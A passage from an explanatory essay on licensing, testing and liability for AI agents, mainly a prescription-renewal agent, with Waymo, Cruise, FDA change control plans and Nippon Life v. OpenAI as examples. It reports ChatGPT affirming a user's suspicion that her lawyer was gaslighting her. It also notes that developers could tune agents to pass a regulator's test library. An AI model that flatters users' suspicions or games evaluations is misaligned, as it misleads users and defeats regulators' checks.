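If a new version arrived every 12 days, a clinic that handles 10,000 renewals a year would process about 340 on each version. Even if all of them were right, the clinic could rule out only failure rates above about 0.9 per cent. A developer with a thousand such clinics would have about 340,000 renewals to sample in the same period. It could pay physicians to check 30,000 for each new version for about $11 million a year, or $1.13 per renewal. A developer with only ten clinics would face the same bill, or more than $110 per renewal.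 Full re-testing of every version would therefore favour the largest developers.

### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, federal law has given the FDA an alternative for medical devices: it can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what result each must achieve, and what risks each could bring. If a change follows the plan, passes its tests, and keeps the device's intended use the same, the developer can release it without applying again. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

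For a renewal agent, such a plan might allow the developer to improve how the software reads scanned letters if the new version caught every instruction to stop a drug in 3,000 test letters. The plan could not allow the agent to start prescribing new drugs. It would also be poorly suited to replacing the underlying model, since the developer can't describe in advance how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave.

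A change control plan is faster and costs less than full re-testing, but it covers only the effects the developer thought to test. In the case of Waymo's August release, for example, a plan for changing the car's predictions might have tested their accuracy but not how the cars behaved beside school buses.

Developers can reduce this risk by running every new version on a large library of old cases, including those that seem unrelated to the change. Once physicians have agreed on the correct decision in 30,000 past renewals, a computer can compare a new version's decisions with theirs at little cost. The regulator would have to keep some of the cases secret and replace them regularly, or developers could adjust their agents to pass. Automatic comparison works for decisions such as whether to renew a drug, but less well for letters and advice, where two good answers may look different and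 a person may have to judge each one.

### Releasing and watching a new version

No test library will contain every situation, so developers often release a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a new fault harms one patient in a thousand. If the developer updated ten of its thousand clinics first, the agent would handle about 3,000 renewals there in 11 days and harm about three patients. The fault would have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in that time. If the developer updated every clinic at once, the agent would harm about 300 patients over the same period.

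A small first stage can still miss a fault that depends on unusual conditions. Waymo did not deploy its August release widely until mid-September, and the first known school-bus incident came after that. The first stage should therefore include clinics with poor records, old software and very ill patients, as well as the large hospitals most willing to take part.

Monitoring protects patients only if someone has to act on the results. A stopping rule sets in advance how many failures will halt the agent. For example, a regulator might accept one serious mistake in 10,000 renewals and require the developer to stop the agent if checks of the first 10,000 found four. An agent that met the standard would have about a 2 per cent chance of being stopped by bad luck, while one that was ten times worse would be stopped about 99 per cent of the time. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every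 serious mistake, which the experiments on automation bias make doubtful. If reviewers caught only a third, the worse agent would have about a 57 per cent chance of continuing.

Each clinic can also test the agent on its own records before using it. A small clinic could never check enough cases to establish a very low failure rate, but it can look for faults in its own set-up with far fewer. In the lisinopril case, staff could have created a fictional patient, scanned a specialist's letter that stopped her drug, and requested a renewal. An agent without access to scanned letters would have failed the first time. Ten or twenty such tests, repeated after every change to the clinic's software, would take little effort and catch faults that thousands of renewals elsewhere would not reveal.

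The remaining option is to attach the credential to the firm's testing process, so that a new version would not need a new licence. Waymo voluntarily does roughly this already. It evaluates each release against internal standards before putting it on the road, and treats its later crash record as a check on that process. The FDA tried something similar in a pilot programme that began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple and Fitbit. The aim was to let developers with a proven record of making good software bring products to market with less review. In 2022 the FDA concluded that it could not implement the approach without new powers from Congress.

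A process credential suits software that changes every few weeks, but it depends heavily on the firm's honesty, which failed at Boeing. It also needs its own evidence, with each release counted as one case. A firm with 30 good releases in a row could still be sending out a faulty version up to one time in ten. A regulator that granted such a credential would need to hear about every release the firm withdrew or corrected, and should still require staged release and local tests for later versions.

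## Which party can be sanctioned, insured or struck off

A licence protects the public only if the regulator can act when the holder breaks its terms. A regulator or court might fine, suspend or strike off the holder, or send someone to prison. These sanctions affect a physician, a clinic, a developer and an AI agent very differently.

### What each sanction does

| Sanction | Supervising human | Deploying firm | Developer | AI agent |
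|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Hurts even when small | Deters if it exceeds what the firm saved | Must be very large to matter | Has no money to pay it |
| Damages | Her insurer usually pays | Insurance and assets cover most claims | Can pay many claims, unless a contract passes them to customers | Has no money to pay them |
| Suspension | Stops her work, but a colleague can take over | Stops the service at that firm | Can stop the product at every customer | Stops every copy the licence covers |
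| Loss of livelihood | Ends a career that took years to build | Closes the business and costs its staff their jobs | Ends a line of business | Has no livelihood |
| Removal from a register | Bars her from work that requires registration | Lets customers and platforms refuse to deal with it | Does the same for all its agents | Lets shops and banks refuse it, though it may return under a new number |
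| Prosecution | Can lead to prison | Can lead to fines, and to prison for managers | Can lead to fines, and to prison for managers | Impossible under current law |

Suspension can hurt a company far more than a fine. On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service nationwide. It later paid about $2 million in federal fines, compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the business. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, though high costs and competition also contributed.

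California could suspend Cruise quickly because few people depended on it to get around. Suspending a prescription agent that a thousand clinics use would be much harder. If the agent handled 10 million renewals a year, physicians would have to handle about 27,000 more each day. At five minutes each, that would occupy about 380 physicians for six hours a day. Some patients would run out of tablets, and stopping certain heart drugs abruptly can be dangerous.

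Regulators may hesitate to use their strongest sanction against a large firm. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents about Enron, an energy company it had audited. Andersen had to stop auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 US employees lost their jobs or moved to other firms. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Also in 2005, another large auditor, KPMG, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million without a trial because a conviction might have left only three big auditors.

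A regulator with narrower sanctions would be more likely to use them. It could require a physician's sign-off for one group of drugs, or order the developer to restore the previous version of the agent. It could also make each clinic show once a year that it can handle a week of renewals without the agent. This yearly test would cost money, but it would make the threat of suspension more believable.

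### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply

Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a principle that helps determine which party to hold liable. Under a related test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost it less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Calabresi's approach also compares the cost of precautions across the parties.

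Suppose unread letters cause one injury every ten years at each clinic, and each injury costs $200,000. The expected loss is $20,000 per clinic per year. The developer could make the agent refuse renewals while a file contains unread documents, which might cost $500,000, or $500 per clinic if it protected a thousand clinics. Connecting the letters might cost each clinic $3,000. Having a physician spend five minutes on each of 10,000 renewals would cost $125,000 a year, far more than the expected loss.

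In this example, the developer can prevent the harm most cheaply. But if 999 of the clinics had already connected their letters, the developer would be spending $500,000 to protect one clinic that could solve the problem for $3,000. Which party can prevent the harm most cheaply therefore depends on the kind of fault and how many customers share it.

| Fault | Example | Who can usually prevent it most cheaply |
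|---|---|---|
| Design | The agent opens a letter and misreads it | The developer, because one correction reaches every customer |
| Configuration | The clinic never connects the letters | The clinic, because it knows where its records are |
| Review | The physician approves a renewal with the specialist's warning on her screen | The physician, if she had time to read it |

If the clinic gave the physician 103 seconds per renewal, shortening her queue might have been the cheapest precaution, and that was the clinic's decision. Making one party pay the whole cost also gives the others less reason to be careful. Utah's draft rule on controllers partly avoids this by letting the patient recover in full from any controller.

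Contracts can also shift the cost to a party that could not have prevented the harm. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screened people for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to bargain for indemnification, a promise by the developer to cover their losses, and to make sure the developer is adequately insured. A small clinic with little bargaining power may instead have to indemnify the developer.

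### The AMA's division of responsibility

The American Medical Association (AMA) issued a liability brief on 29 October 2026 that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's view that physicians cannot be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when they do not control much of how companies build and deploy it.

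A party's responsibility depends on its authority, its information and its ability to prevent the harm. In the lisinopril case, the physician had the authority to overrule the renewal but lacked the information, while the clinic and the developer could each have prevented the harm.

In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim reports that, under the proposal, hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required physicians to use the product. The AMA's example is an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which a physician may have no way of checking.

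The AMA has an interest in these rules because it represents physicians. Its *white house ai action plan* supports limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. The AMA also wants physicians to direct AI agents, which is somewhat awkward alongside its wish to make them less liable when the agents fail. The two demands are compatible if physicians stay liable for mistakes they had a fair chance to catch. Broader protection would remove one reason to review the agent's work carefully.

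Other groups also want someone else to carry the burden. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in them. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. But developers can't monitor their products well without hospitals' reports.

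### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A federal court in Illinois is considering whether rules against unauthorised practice of law bind the company behind a chatbot. The case began after Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024 and gave up the right to bring it again. She later suspected that the settlement contained errors, but her lawyer told her she could not reopen the claim.

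According to Nippon's complaint, as recounted in *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026), Dela Torre then uploaded her lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired him, tried to reopen the case herself, and filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that when the court turned her down, she used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit against Nippon.

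Nippon sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026 and asked for $10.3 million. It made three claims:

- ChatGPT practised law without a licence.
- OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break her settlement agreement.
- OpenAI helped her to abuse the court's procedures.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever". The company's usage policies forbid using ChatGPT for legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to the ABA Journal.

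The simplest defence to the first claim is that ChatGPT is a program, not a lawyer, and that Dela Torre used it while representing herself, which anyone may do without a licence. Nippon's choice of statute may strengthen that defence. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, explains that Illinois's Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed persons from practising law, while a 1917 act bans corporations from providing legal services. The 1917 act seems to fit OpenAI better, but Nippon relied on the Attorney Act.

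If OpenAI wins on this claim, a neighbour who had drafted the same motions for Dela Torre could be in more legal trouble than a company whose product drafts such motions for thousands of people. If Nippon wins, OpenAI would have to restrict what ChatGPT says about individual cases, because Illinois has no licence for OpenAI to apply for.

That would affect many people who have no lawyer. Pierga notes that people representing themselves brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18 per cent of filings by people without lawyers, though AI-detection software can be wrong.

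Nippon's other two claims do not require the court to decide whether software can practise law. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, by the attorney Eran Kahana, argues that the dispute is really about a defective product. OpenAI advertised that its model could pass the bar exam, so it should have expected people to use ChatGPT for legal disputes. Kahana thinks the company could have built the system to refuse to draw legal conclusions about a particular person's case, and that a disclaimer in the terms of service does not cure a design fault.

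Nippon would have difficulty with a product liability claim because its losses were purely financial, and Illinois courts generally don't let people recover such losses that way. Product liability may better suit a California lawsuit by a Florida pastor who used ChatGPT himself. He alleges that its medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

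Kahana would also give developers some legal protection if an outside body certified their systems. A certified system would refuse to give legal conclusions tailored to a user's case, keep records of its reasoning, and warn users when it lacked information about the local rules or the stage of their case. The warning might have helped Dela Torre. The refusals would be a more serious drawback, since a person who can't afford a lawyer usually needs an answer about her own case.

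Kalish described the case as pending on 9 October 2026. Other states define unauthorised practice differently and could reach a different result, whatever the court decides about the Attorney Act.

### Harm from several companies' agents

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to someone else. If the lisinopril case had happened in California, neither the clinic nor the developer could have used the agent's autonomy as a defence, though each could still have argued that the other was at fault.

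The law is harder to apply when agents from several companies work together. Suppose a clinic's main agent sends a scanned letter to a second company's agent, which reads it, and then to a third company's agent, which summarises it. The summary leaves out the letter's instruction to stop lisinopril, and the main agent renews the drug. The main agent chose the other agents while working, so nobody at the clinic knew that the other two companies were involved.

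In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan explains why it is hard to assign liability under existing law when a chain of AI agents causes harm. Product liability rules for faulty components assume that a manufacturer selected the components in advance. Employers are liable for what their employees do within their jobs, but no employer authorised the particular chain of agents. Courts can divide fault among several wrongdoers only if someone can establish what each contributed, and most multi-agent systems don't record what passes from one agent to the next.

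Srinivasan proposes compulsory records at every handover, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also carry an identity that links it to its developer. Legislators could then let the victim recover full damages from any one of the companies, divide the damages by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent was mainly responsible.

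A presumption that the company behind the coordinating agent is liable would be the easiest rule for a patient to use, because she would need to identify only that company. The company could then use the records to recover money from the others. The rule would also give it a reason to let its agent work only with reliable partners. But the company may be a start-up with very little money.

### Insurance and holders without assets

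A company that can't pay for the harm it causes also has less reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer has assets of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $50,000 is worth taking. But the developer can lose no more than $1 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

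Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full $20 million would charge the developer at least $200,000 a year without the precaution and much less with it, so taking the precaution would save the developer money. This works only if the insurer can check that the developer has taken it.

If insurance is compulsory, insurers partly do the job of a licensing board, because a company that cannot get cover cannot operate. Compulsory insurance could replace a licence for an agent that buys household goods, because the losses are mostly financial and customers notice them. It is a poor replacement in medicine, because compensation cannot undo a death and patients may never connect an injury with the agent that caused it. If no one makes a claim, the insurer does not pay and has no reason to raise the premium. Insurance works better in medicine as an addition to a licence.

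Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. Legislators would have to decide how much is adequate and keep the figure up to date. In US trucking, the required minimum has not kept up with inflation. Interstate carriers of ordinary freight must have at least $750,000 of cover, a figure that dates from the 1980s and would need to be more than $2 million now to have the same value.

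AI agents are also harder to insure than trucks because every copy can fail at once. Suppose one agent's mistakes cause 100 injuries a year, each costing $200,000. The insurer can plan to pay about $20 million every year. Now suppose the agent causes no injuries for nine years, and then a faulty update causes 1,000 in the tenth. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer needs $200 million in a single year. It will charge more, limit the cover or refuse it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A law that made insurance compulsory could therefore shut out careful developers if insurers declined to cover them.

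Insurance also has to outlast the company, since some injuries appear years after the mistake. The Solicitors Regulation Authority requires a law firm that closes to have six years of cover for later claims. A similar rule for AI companies would protect patients if a developer failed or an owner closed one company and opened another. If the agent itself held the licence, someone would still have to buy the policy. Tracing the agent to its owner would not help the patient much if the owner was bankrupt.

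### The case against any licence

Some economists would object to these licences whoever held them. Friedman expected licensing boards to protect the trade from competitors, and later research gives his argument some support.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Kleiner and Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers valued the licensed work more highly, but only enough to offset about 80 per cent of the increase in prices. Overall, licensing reduced the value that an occupation created for its workers and customers by about 12 per cent.

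In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that stricter limits on what nurse practitioners could do without physicians raised the price of a child's check-up by 3 to 16 per cent. They found no sign that these limits lowered infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Requiring a physician to supervise every AI agent could likewise raise prices without making care safer, although evidence about nurses can't establish that agents are safe without supervision.

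Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, found in *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) that state law required about 85 per cent of US licensing boards to have a majority of members from the profession they regulated. Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) reports her account of a Tennessee programmer who sold facial recognition software to help schools and hospitals keep out known sex offenders. The state board for alarm installers told him he needed an installer's licence. Getting one would have taken months, competitors caught up, and he lost the business. The same board pursued someone for putting up a neighbour's doorbell camera.

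Allensworth told Marketplace that board members know their profession well but are not experts in regulation and do not see how licensing slows the use of new technology. Her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025) adds that boards can be lenient towards members of their own profession, including physicians who have seriously harmed patients. A medical board that controlled licences for AI agents might therefore be too strict with the agents and too lenient with the physicians who supervise them.

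Courts can limit this behaviour. In North Carolina, a dental board made up mostly of dentists ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, which they did for less than dentists charged. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade could face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervised it. A state that gave physicians power over AI licences would have to supervise their decisions or leave them open to the same claims.

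Large AI companies could also shape the rules in their favour. Testing costs a small developer far more per renewal than it costs a large one, so a large developer could sincerely support strict tests and still benefit when those tests keep newcomers out. The Cicero act's two-thirds rule would make it harder for physicians to block AI companies, but it would not stop large companies from shutting out small ones.

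Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that Kleiner and Soltas compare occupations that only some states license, so their comparison can't show what would happen if a state stopped licensing physicians. There is also evidence that licensing can save lives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that early twentieth-century US laws requiring midwives to have licences reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 per cent. Midwives' training varied greatly at the time, and mothers had little chance of judging their skill beforehand. Patients who use an AI agent today are in a similar position.

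A licence for an agent would also affect prices differently from a licence for a person. When a state makes physicians train for longer, fewer people become physicians, but once an agent has passed its tests, its developer can run as many copies as customers want. The main risk is therefore that only a few developers get agents licensed and can charge high prices. A regulator could reduce this risk by paying for a shared library of test cases, charging small developers lower fees, and offering cheaper licences for agents that do only a few low-risk tasks. It could also appoint patients, safety engineers and economists to the board and keep physicians and developers in the minority.

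State laws reserve much legal and medical work for licensed people, so if a legislature abolished the licence for AI agents, the agents might be unable to do that work lawfully. To open the market to them, the legislature would also have to change the rules on unauthorised practice. Until it did, the existing professions would stay protected from AI competitors without having to defend a new licensing scheme.
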